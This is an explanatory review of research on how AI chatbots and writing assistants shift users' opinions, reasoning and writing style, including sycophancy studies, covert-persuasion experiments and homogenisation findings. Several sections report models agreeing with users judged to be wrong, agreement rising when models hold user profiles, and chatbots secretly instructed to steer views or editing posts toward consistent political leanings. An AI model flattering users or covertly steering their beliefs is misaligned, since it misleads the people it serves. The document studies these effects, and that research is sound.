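The largest test of assistants with an ordinary level of agreement found the reverse of what most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a pool of 30, which included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

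The chatbot supported the user's initial leaning in 62% of its arguments. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive these people apart. When the chatbot was told to be more supportive, its share of supporting arguments rose to 77% and the convergence almost vanished, but people still did not move apart.

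Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to agree with them, so they give its support less weight. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits this explanation. The ideal reasoner in Batista and Griffiths' proof goes wrong because she doesn't discount the chatbot's support.

The experiments also differed in how much opposing material users saw. In the decision experiment, 38% of the chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and decisions converged more where that share was higher. In the number game, a sequence that fits the user's guess can't show them that the guess is wrong. Long-held political views may also be harder to moderate than a decision someone first considered a minute ago. An ordinary assistant that agrees with people therefore doesn't always entrench their views, but it can when it leaves out most of the evidence and arguments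 against those views.

### When the assistant remembers the user

Those experiments mostly used models that knew nothing about the user beyond the current conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a response as agreement if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

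Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 36% of the time. Giving the models a short profile of the user, based on the two weeks of conversation, raised agreement by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations had much smaller effects on these three models, but raised agreement by 25 points for Llama 4 Scout. Neither the profile nor the full conversations significantly changed how often GPT-5.1 agreed.

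The information about the students may not explain the increases. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, and that instruction may have mattered more than the profile's contents. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political topics, their explanations came closer to a student's views if the model could accurately infer those views. The shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Access to the student's history did not have this effect by itself. Jain and colleagues measured the models' responses and did not test whether the students' beliefs changed.

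### Accounts of people led to false theories

Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. A careful person can be misled in this way too, and her habits can contribute. When she asks which parts of a theory are plausible, she prompts the assistant to find some. When she raises objections and the assistant first resists but then agrees, she seems to have persuaded an independent mind with good arguments. She revises the theory to deal with each problem, so it becomes more elaborate and more her own. When friends raise doubts, the assistant can answer each one within seconds. If it also stores memories, a new conversation may not give her a fresh opinion.

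United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model that supports this argument. In the model, even an ideally rational person can spiral into a false belief, because each validation leads her to propose a bolder version of her idea.

The individual cases and the theory don't establish how often this happens. People who talk to a chatbot for 300 hours without serious harm don't make the news, and some of those who went astray might have done so with books and internet forums. The experiments don't establish a rate either. In the three-week study, people's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, but the researchers cleared the chat history after each conversation. Those conditions are very different from working on one theory for months with an assistant that remembers it.

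### When agreement is correct

Sometimes the user is right, and an honest adviser would agree with her. Li and colleagues' definition of sycophancy excludes such agreement, and it also excludes changing an answer in response to better evidence. A high rate of agreement is therefore a problem only if the assistant would also have agreed with people who were wrong.

An assistant that objects to everything is no more informative than one that agrees with everything. If it would have doubted Marta's theory whether or not the traffic was to blame, its doubts shouldn't change how likely she thinks the theory is. If she was right, losing confidence would make her belief less accurate. The disapproving model in the study of real conflicts criticised everyone, presumably including some people who had behaved well. If those people became more willing to apologise as a result, their judgement had not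 improved.

Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident. Researchers can check whether people were too confident when a question has a known answer, but not when it asks for an opinion on gun control. In the number game, about 94% of people with the unmodified model had the wrong rule, so their confidence should have fallen. In the decision tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations despite its bias towards the user's leaning.

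### Telling agreement from a leaning in the data

The same assistant can agree with users who state a firm view and steer those who haven't yet taken a position. GPT-3's inline suggestions tended to do this before researchers added an instruction to prevent it.

The table shows what this would look like for an assistant that leans in favour of a proposal. The numbers are invented, and the three groups are the same size. Each number is a shift, in standard deviations, relative to a control group that started with the same view. Positive numbers mean movement towards the proposal.

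| What the assistant does | Supporters | Undecided | Opponents | Average shift | Change in gap between supporters and opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls everyone towards its leaning | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Confirms whatever people think | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Leads the undecided and confirms the rest | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.07 | +0.4 |
| Brings opposing sides closer | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

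The average alone would be misleading. In two of the rows it is zero, although two thirds of the people changed their views, and in the third row readers could easily mistake it for a small shift in everyone's views. Researchers need to record people's views before assigning them to an assistant, and then estimate its effect on supporters and opponents separately. The change in the gap is the effect on supporters minus the effect on opponents. For the ordinary chatbot in the decision experiment, the effect was −0.113 on supporters and +0.103 on opponents, so the gap changed by −0.216.

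Real data can also combine these patterns. In the study by Potter and colleagues, the conversations moved Trump's supporters and neutral voters towards Biden but had no significant effect on Biden's supporters. The models may have pulled everyone towards Biden but also given his supporters reasons for doubt that cancelled out the pull. Or his supporters may have started so near the top of the scale that they had little room to move. Asking them how likely they were to change their minds could help distinguish these explanations, because people who give the same top rating can differ in how firmly they hold that view.

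## Effects on reasoning and on the range of ideas

Marta could finish her letter believing the same thing just as firmly as before, but having done less of the thinking behind it. The assistant could also have given her the same reasons it gave everyone else who asked about the street.

### Thinking less and becoming worse at thinking

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work of a task. A writer offloads when an assistant finds her arguments, puts them in order or chooses her words. In reactive writing, where she mainly judges and extends suggestions, she also offloads much of the search for ideas. This may be sensible, and it may leave her more time to think about something else.

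Using AI has made a person worse at thinking if she now reasons less well without it than she used to. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses separate variables for this ability and for the share of demanding steps she hands over to AI in a given period. She could hand over nearly every step in one period and still reason as well as before without AI in the next.

A student who writes ten essays with an assistant may lose no ability and still fall behind classmates who write ten alone, because they got practice that she missed. Researchers can't tell missed practice from lost ability by comparing the students only at the end. They would also need to know how well she wrote unaided at the start.

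### Brain activity while writing essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one could use a search engine, and one had no tools. Everyone wrote in three sessions over four months while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. They had 20 minutes per essay, according to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*.

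The researchers measured connectivity, or how closely the signals at different electrodes are related, and reported that it was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in ChatGPT users. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after finishing. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided and showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of under-engagement. They use the term "cognitive debt" for the harm they think builds up with AI use.

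Most of these results reflect people offloading work to ChatGPT within a session. People who let it write their sentences are right to feel that the writing is less their own, and a sentence they have only read is harder to quote than one they worked to compose. Only the fourth session provides evidence about ability, and it had the fewest participants.

In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study of this design needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual standard, an 80% chance, would still require about 100. They also found that two passages in the paper report opposite results for quoting in the fourth session. The brain analysis may have involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the paper doesn't make clear how the researchers corrected for running so many. By one count, the ChatGPT group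 had more significant connections in one frequency band than the group without tools.

People who used a search engine were no worse at quoting their essays than people without tools. This is also a problem for the idea of cognitive debt, because they should have had some trouble if relying on outside help weakened memory in general. Stanković and colleagues think the results reflect where people directed their attention during the task more than any difference in their capacity to learn. They add that the fourth session reused earlier prompts, so familiarity with the topic could have affected the recordings. Lack of practice could also have affected them, because the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study.

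### A test one week later

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a larger experiment that tested what students could do without AI. They gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which students could use AI during that time. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, both without AI.

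Students who had been free to use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the control group on the first test and 0.27 higher a week later. On the later test, they got about 54% correct, compared with 49% for the control group. The confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.04 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it makes a large loss of learning very unlikely in this setting.

Students with access to AI were also more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about 40% of the immediate gain. The later test is better evidence, although students who cheated on the first test may have cheated again.

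Some differences in writing also lasted. On a ten-point scale, the AI group's first essays scored 0.42 points higher for style and clarity, and the essays the group wrote unaided a week later scored 0.40 points higher. These scores combine ratings from human graders and a language model, and the later ones cover only about 150 of the 204 students who returned. Even so, they are evidence against the idea that a session with ChatGPT makes people worse at writing.

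### What people use the assistant for

The two experiments gave students different reasons to think. Kosmyna and colleagues asked for a timed essay, which participants could complete by pasting in ChatGPT's text. Contractor and Reyes told students that later assessments would test their understanding, and correct answers earned tickets in a prize draw. In the chat logs, students most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. The experiments also measured different outcomes, since a student can forget the wording of her essay and still understand its subject.

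Contractor and Reyes compared two kinds of ChatGPT user with a control group. Students who asked for explanations or feedback wrote essays 0.44 standard deviations better than the control group's a week later. Students who had it draft text handed in better essays than the control group on the day they used it, but their essays a week later were no better. This fits the idea that the type of use matters, but the students chose how to use the tool, some belonged to both groups, and the groups were small.

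Contractor and Reyes also review other research with similar findings. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high school students who had unrestricted access to a chatbot for mathematics practice later did 0.19 standard deviations worse without it. A version that gave hints and withheld solutions largely avoided the harm, although a student who wants to finish her homework will find a solution more useful than an explanation. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an online tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve for them, and they did worse on later supervised questions.

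Teaching people to write with AI may change how they use it. The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds* describes an Iowa State University course on writing with AI, taken by 38 undergraduates. In one exercise, they had to produce convincing falsehoods with invented sources. A journalism student got poor opening paragraphs from ChatGPT, then had more success by explaining the rules for such paragraphs and asking for feedback on the student's own attempt. The researchers concluded that students' effort may move from composing towards planning and judging. Their evidence was the reflections of students who had been taught to work this way, and they don't claim that any student became a better writer.

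In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*, Umarova, Wise and colleagues (2025) found that how students worked affected their production of new ideas more than the type of AI assistant did, though they had expected the assistant to matter most. They had 29 students write two articles each from charts about topics such as gun violence. For one article the assistant proposed next sentences, and for the other it asked questions about what the student had not yet addressed. The questions led to somewhat more new ideas.

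One student writing about climate change received an awkward suggestion from the assistant about efficient road networks. The student wondered what it meant, looked up how city planning affects the climate, and took the article in that direction. Two others collected many of the assistant's questions, sorted them by topic and edited them into prose instead of answering them. Another student assembled a whole article from suggestions, first read it properly in the interview afterwards, and said, "This doesn't make any sense!"

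The cases are more convincing than the measurements. Umarova and colleagues classified sessions partly by whether the student contributed new ideas, which helps explain why sessions with an active student produced more of them. Their score for new ideas also depends heavily on how much text a student adds. It divides the similarity between two successive versions by one more than the number of sentences added, then subtracts the result from 1. If the similarity is 0.9, adding one sentence scores 0.55 and adding nine scores 0.91, even if the nine repeat one another. Nobody wrote without an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether either assistant was better than none.

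### When everyone's writing becomes more alike

People can think hard with an assistant and still end up writing much like everyone else who uses it. Researchers call this homogenisation, and it can affect style, ideas or both.

There is strong evidence that rewriting with AI makes style more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Nature Human Behaviour), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50% across models and types of text, which means the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, fell by about 11 to 29%.

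The researchers say that the core content survived, because 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to the original. But embeddings capture negation poorly, so this result is better evidence that the texts kept their subject than that they kept their claims.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts over several years. Variation in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, though in the abstracts the decline had begun earlier and then became steeper. For the stories and abstracts, the share of text that a detector classed as AI-generated helped predict later falls in variation. Other changes over the same years could have produced this pattern, so the rewriting experiment is better evidence that models reduce variation.

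In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some wrote alone and others had inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Nobody had told the model to favour one culture, so the study tested a fairly ordinary assistant.

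The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Indian participants moved further towards the Americans' unaided style than Americans moved towards the Indians'. The assistant's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. Most people ignored these suggestions. About the same share of Indian participants wrote about Christmas with suggestions (14%) as without them (13%).

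The larger change was in how they described their own culture. One person writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another writing with AI suggestions mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Someone writing alone about biryani described the Malabar style, which uses nutmeg, and what to serve with it, while an assisted writer praised its "rich flavors and spices". Both assisted writers chose an Indian subject but told the reader less about it.

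Agarwal and colleagues make the difference in similarity look more certain than it is. Their test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, but only 118 people wrote the texts, and each text appears in dozens of pairs. But a separate test supports the main finding. A program that guessed the writer's country from the text was right 91% of the time without suggestions and 84% with them. For the emails, which rarely mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Guessing "India" every time would have been right 55% of the time.

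### How a group can lose ideas while every text improves

Suppose four residents write to the council with proposals for the shopping street. Without AI, each thinks of three, and all twelve are different. Now suppose each writes with an assistant that offers everyone the same three good proposals: bicycle racks, later buses and a covered market. Each resident adopts them and keeps only the best of her own, so every letter makes four proposals instead of three. But the council receives only seven different proposals instead of twelve, three from the assistant and one from each resident. With a hundred residents, the total would fall from 300 to 103.

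Real people repeat one another even when they write alone, so the actual loss would be smaller. The council may be better off with the second set of letters if it wants a sensible measure with wide support, but if it wants a solution that few people would think of, it has lost five chances to find one. Each resident's own letter got better, so none of them has a reason to stop using the assistant. The residents never read one another's letters, so the loss can happen without a leaning spreading from person to person.

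Using different assistants might widen the range of ideas less than one would hope. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which chatbots matched or beat people on individual creative tasks, but different chatbots gave very similar answers.

### Scientists' grant proposals

The range of ideas matters a great deal in research funding. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5,700 confidential proposals that scientists at two US universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It also analysed some 131,000 public descriptions of projects that the two agencies had funded.

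To estimate AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and noted which words became more or less common. They then estimated how much of each later abstract resembled the rewritten text. To measure distinctiveness, they calculated how far each abstract's embedding was from the embeddings of all the projects the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts within each year by that distance.

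Grant abstracts with more signs of AI use were more similar to recently funded work. When ranked by their difference from that work, abstracts with high AI use placed about 5 percentile points lower than those with low use among NSF awards, and about 4 points lower among NIH awards. The analysis compares each scientist only with herself, so the pattern isn't just a result of less original scientists using more AI. At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, and the funded projects produced about 5% more papers, with no detectable increase in highly cited ones. At the NSF, AI use was unrelated to funding or to the number of papers.

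According to an article on The Living Library, the researchers had AI rewrite existing abstracts and found that the abstracts' positions hardly changed. This suggests that the ideas themselves were more conventional, not just the wording. But AI may not be the cause, since the same scientist might use AI for a routine project and write the ambitious one herself.

The detection method could also create part of the link. It uses the same abstract as the distinctiveness score, so abstracts full of standard phrases might look both AI-written and conventional. Repeating the analysis on grants from 2022, before scientists had ChatGPT, would test this. If abstracts that looked AI-written were already less distinctive then, AI use can't fully explain the link.

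Qian and colleagues found that AI-assisted proposals ranked as more conventional than others from the same year. They describe their results as evidence that ideas are already homogenising, but the ranks can't show this for funded research as a whole, because the average rank is about 50 every year however narrow or broad the ideas are.

### Essays that did not become more alike

Contractor and Reyes found no homogenisation in their students' essays. The average similarity between essays on the same prompt was 0.79 in the control group and practically the same in the group with AI. Given the margin of error, an increase of more than about 0.01 is unlikely. Essays on the same topic but with a different prompt had a similarity of 0.71, so the measure could detect fairly modest differences in content.

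One reason may be that the control group's essays already had a lot in common, because every student working on a topic received the same introductory reading. About a third of the students with access to ChatGPT never used it, and many of the others asked it to explain something and then wrote the essay themselves. The Indian and American participants, by contrast, wrote from their own lives, and those with suggestions took about half of their text from the assistant.

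## How long the changes last and whether they add up

The main co-writing experiments measured attitudes shortly after the task but not later, so it is unknown whether the shifts in opinion lasted even until the next day. The second 2026 experiment also measured opinions weeks before the task, but no later co-writing study appears to have measured them weeks after it.

Marta's rating may return from 4 to 5 by the weekend, in which case the assistant has changed little except one questionnaire answer. If it is still 4 when she next writes about the street, the assistant can move it further. Persistence is the share of a shift that remains after a given time. Researchers calculate it by dividing the later difference between the treated and control groups by the difference right after the task. If the groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations at first and by 0.05 a month later, persistence after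 a month is 25%.

### What remained after weeks or months

The evidence on how long the changes last comes from situations that only partly resemble co-writing. The closest in subject to the 2023 co-writing experiment is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot platform, recruited US voters to use it, and in one early test paid them to discuss social media with it. They secretly instructed the chatbot to argue to some users, chosen at random, that social media is good for mental health. The other users got a balanced account. The immediate effect was similar in size to that of the 2023 experiment, but people were chatting rather than writing a text of their own.

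In three other studies, the model argued openly for a position. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group chatted about something else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had models try to persuade UK adults on political issues and asked some of them for their views again a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used similar conversations and reached 2,782 people again after five to ten months.

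*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments at a Swedish university, with 140 and then 232 participants, that involved no AI or persuasion. Participants rated political proposals on a tablet, which secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. When they then went over their answers with the experimenter, they corrected about half of the altered ones and accepted the rest as their own, as in earlier choice-blindness experiments. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

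| What people did | Time until follow-up | Immediate shift | Later shift | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed their own conspiracy theory | 2 months | 16.8 points | About the same | About 100% |
| Discussed politics (2025 study) | 1 month | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36–42% |
| Discussed politics (2026 study) | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Discussed social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 58% |
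| Discussed social media | 9 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.03 SD | 16% |
| Reviewed altered answers (first experiment) | 1 week | 12.8 points | 4.6 points | 36% |
| Reviewed altered answers (second experiment) | 1 week | 12.1 points | 7.3 points | 60% |

Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and SD stands for standard deviations. The points for the 2025 study are estimates based on its finding that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, further than a written message did. The figures for altered answers are averages that include both the answers people accepted and the ones they corrected.

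Most of the shifts faded substantially, but the drop in conspiracy beliefs did not fade at all. After two months, belief in 15 other theories, most of which had not come up in the conversation, was also still 2.5 points lower, compared with 3.1 points at first. Costello and colleagues think the change lasted because people had seriously considered the evidence. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true. Someone who learns why her best argument for a theory fails can remember that reason later, as Ruth could with the rare-disease groups.

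The social media test offers some support for this idea. Participants whose chatbot had praised social media became less likely to say that scientists agree it is harmful, and more than half of that change remained eight weeks later. Their answers on whether social media does more good than harm for mental health shifted much less, by 0.07 standard deviations, and the difference was not detectable in any later survey. This question is the most similar to the one in the 2023 co-writing experiment, but the initial shift was too small for the researchers to measure with any precision how much of it lasted.

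Good evidence can't fully explain the difference, because the political conversations were also full of factual claims, and their effects shrank by more than half within a month. The political effects may have faded faster because people hear more about politics afterwards. A voter who has changed her mind about immigration will hear the opposing arguments again in the news, but over the next two months few people will try to persuade a former believer in a conspiracy theory to believe it again.

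The exact shares depend on who answers the follow-up and on the comparison group. About 14% of the participants in the conspiracy study did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the remaining shift would be 12.7 points, about three quarters of the initial shift. Comparison groups can also change over time. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) analyses an experiment in which a chatbot corrected people's misconceptions. Their advantage over people who had a neutral conversation shrank by 15.8 points in two months, but about 62% of that decline came from changes in the neutral group. Small samples are another problem. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

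The longest follow-up also helps check for demand effects, because few people would still be trying to please the researchers, or to look consistent with what they wrote in a chat, ten months after the conversation. The remaining shift of 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) is therefore probably a real change in attitude, though a small one. Shifts produced by human persuaders, including champion debaters, faded at least as much, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there is no sign that shifts fade more when an AI causes them.

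### Reasons that people supply themselves

A writer who accepts a suggestion often goes on to justify it, as P7 did in the interviews by Bhat and colleagues. Strandberg and colleagues tested whether justifying an answer matters by asking half of their participants only to confirm each answer, and the other half to explain it as well. Nobody gave them arguments, so those who accepted an altered answer and had to explain it made up their own reasons for a position they had not taken.

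Explaining an answer made the shift larger. Across both experiments, when people had only confirmed the answers, ratings moved about 17 points further for accepted answers than for corrected ones. When people had explained the answers, the difference was about 26 points. A week later, both differences had shrunk by roughly 8 points, to about 9 and 18, so people who gave reasons kept about 70% of the shift and the others kept 54%.

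These figures don't come from a purely random comparison, because people chose which answers to correct, and those who had to explain their answers corrected more of them. They may have accepted the answers they cared less about, where their attitudes would be easier to change. The length of the explanation also made no detectable difference for accepted answers, although longer explanations should have had more effect if each additional reason strengthened the new attitude.

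Still, an opinion can remain changed for a week even when no one has argued for it. At the second follow-up, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second, were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers the tablet had not changed. If co-writing works in the same way, a suggestion that a writer has to defend in her next sentence should affect her opinion for longer than one she accepts and forgets.

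### Repeated exposure

Someone who uses an assistant every day could be influenced many times, and the effects might accumulate. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, describes an experiment with happy and sad faces in which a small bias passed from people to an AI system and back to other people. Exactly half of the sets of faces were sadder on average, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

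The system exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were unreliable. When the faces in the training data don't reliably predict the answers, a system can improve its predictions by choosing the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the system on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", and it reproduced the 3-point bias without enlarging it. When the labels were random apart from the same small bias, the system answered "more sad" every time.

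New participants then worked with the biased system for 300 rounds. Even the answers they gave before seeing the system's answers became more biased over time, going from 51% "more sad" in the first block of rounds to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

Glickman and Sharot's results are good evidence that the effects of many small exposures can build up while people are working with a system. But the participants were making quick judgements that had a correct answer, and Glickman and Sharot measured the increase in bias during the work, so the results don't show how much of it would have lasted until the next day.

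The main experiment by Velez and colleagues covered a longer period of more ordinary use. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in a sentence or two when a conversation touched on topics like jobs or taxes. A comparison group of 1,738 people used the chatbot without these instructions. By the end, the hidden instructions had shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. Some of the comparison group then had a single open argument with a chatbot, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

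This experiment doesn't rule out that small influences add up, because the average participant had only about 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and more than half had none. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the topic were no more affected than those with the fewest, but the two groups differed by only about one persuasive conversation.

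The effect may also fade. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among everyone who had one in the week before. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to test persistence directly, but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

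Co-writing gives an assistant more opportunities to influence someone's views within a session, since the person is already writing about the topic and may see a new suggestion at every pause. But most people rarely write about the same public question twice. The effects of separate sessions are most likely to add up for someone who returns to one subject for weeks, such as a campaigner or a student writing a thesis.

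### How sessions could add up

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how persistence would affect such a person. The assistant's position starts 2 points away from the writer's on an attitude scale. Each session closes 20% of the remaining gap, and a fraction r of the distance she has moved from her original position remains at the start of the next session.

The first session moves her 0.4 points. If r is 0.5, she is 0.2 points from her original position when the second session starts. The gap is now 1.8 points, and the second session closes 0.36 points of it, which takes her to 0.56. The third takes her to about 0.62. The increases get smaller because she loses more between sessions and has a smaller gap left to close.

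In general, if her displacement is x just after one session, it is rx before the next one. The next session adds 0.2(2 − rx), so her new displacement is 0.4 + 0.8rx. It settles at the value where a further session leaves it unchanged:

x = 0.4 + 0.8rx, so x = 0.4 / (1 − 0.8r)

If none of the shift lasts until the next session (r = 0), she ends every session 0.4 points from her original position. If half of it lasts, that distance levels off at 0.67 points, and if 90% lasts, at 1.43 points. If all of it lasts, she gradually moves all the way to the assistant's position.

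The next table shows the same calculation for assistants with weaker and stronger effects per session. Each entry is the displacement just after a session, once it has settled.

| Share of the gap closed per session | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.74 |

Making each session four times as strong makes the final displacement four times as large when none of it persists between sessions, but only about 1.7 times as large when 90% persists (r = 0.9). The weakest assistant in the table moves its user further with 90% persistence than the strongest does with none. The gap is wider just before a session, when the weakest assistant's user is still 0.95 points from her original position and the strongest assistant's user has returned to hers. If an experiment measured attitudes only after one session,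 the strongest assistant would wrongly appear to have the larger long-term effect of the two.

The value of r also depends on how often she writes. In the social media test, 58% of the shift remained after three weeks. If it faded at a constant rate, about 97% would remain after one day and 84% after one week. With a 20% session, she would settle at 1.8 points if she wrote daily, 1.2 if she wrote weekly, and 0.75 if she wrote every three weeks.

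### Which assumptions could fail

A constant rate of fading predicts a shift of 0.03 standard deviations after nine weeks in the social media test, which is what Velez and colleagues found. It fits the political conversations poorly. If 40% of a shift remained after one month and fading continued at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but the longer follow-up found that 14% did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that part of a shift fades quickly and another part lasts.

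Whether what is left of a shift is permanent or keeps fading could make a large difference. Suppose 15% of each new shift becomes permanent and the rest disappears before the next session. Each session then permanently closes 3% of the remaining gap between the writer's position and the assistant's, so after 23 sessions she would be halfway there and still moving. If the 15% also kept fading at the same rate, she would never move more than 0.45 points toward the assistant's position. A single follow-up could not distinguish these cases, because 85% of the first shift would be gone in both.

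The calculation also assumes that every session closes the same share of the gap. Later sessions might close a smaller share because the assistant repeats arguments the writer has already heard, or because she notices that it is one-sided. Users of the chatbot with hidden instructions were slightly more likely than others to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. The effect might instead grow if writers come to trust the assistant. Bhat and colleagues found that good experiences with an assistant increased writers' trust in it and reliance on it, although three of their 19 participants felt that it constantly intruded.

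An assistant that adapts to the writer's text may change its position as she changes hers. Once she has moved towards its original position, it may help her argue for her new opinion instead of moving her further. That would limit how far she moves, but it could also make the change last longer by giving her practice in defending it.

Researchers could measure most of this by having people write about the same question with an AI assistant every week and asking for their attitudes before and after each session. The answers before a session would show how much of the earlier change had lasted, and the change during the session would show whether the assistant was still having the same effect.

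## Effects on the opinion of a whole group

If the effect measured in 2023 shrinks in proportion to an assistant's leaning, an ordinary assistant might move a writer's attitude by only 0.05 standard deviations. That would hardly matter to one writer, but it could change the result of a close vote. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters is deciding whether to close Marta's street, 49% are in favour, and opinions follow a bell curve. If everyone writes about the proposal with the same assistant and moves 0.05 standard deviations in favour, about 200 voters cross the midpoint and it passes with 51%.

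If each voter's assistant instead pushes just as hard but in a random direction, about 100 voters cross the midpoint each way, and the net change is typically around 10 votes. In a city of a million, the shared leaning would move about 20,000 votes and the random ones about 100. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains that the same principle applies to forecasting. Averaging many forecasts cancels people's independent errors and keeps what they have in common, which helps only if what they have in common is correct.

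### Posts that changed sides

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models lean the same way when they edit. The researchers gave nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) human-written texts on 13 contested topics. The models either turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post or improved an existing Twitter post. They were told to keep the user's voice and meaning.

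Five embedding-based classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers used equal numbers of texts on each side where they could, and defined a model's bias on a topic as the average change in score. The models' biases were mostly in the same direction. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as for gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately with its edits (r = 0.41). For example, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

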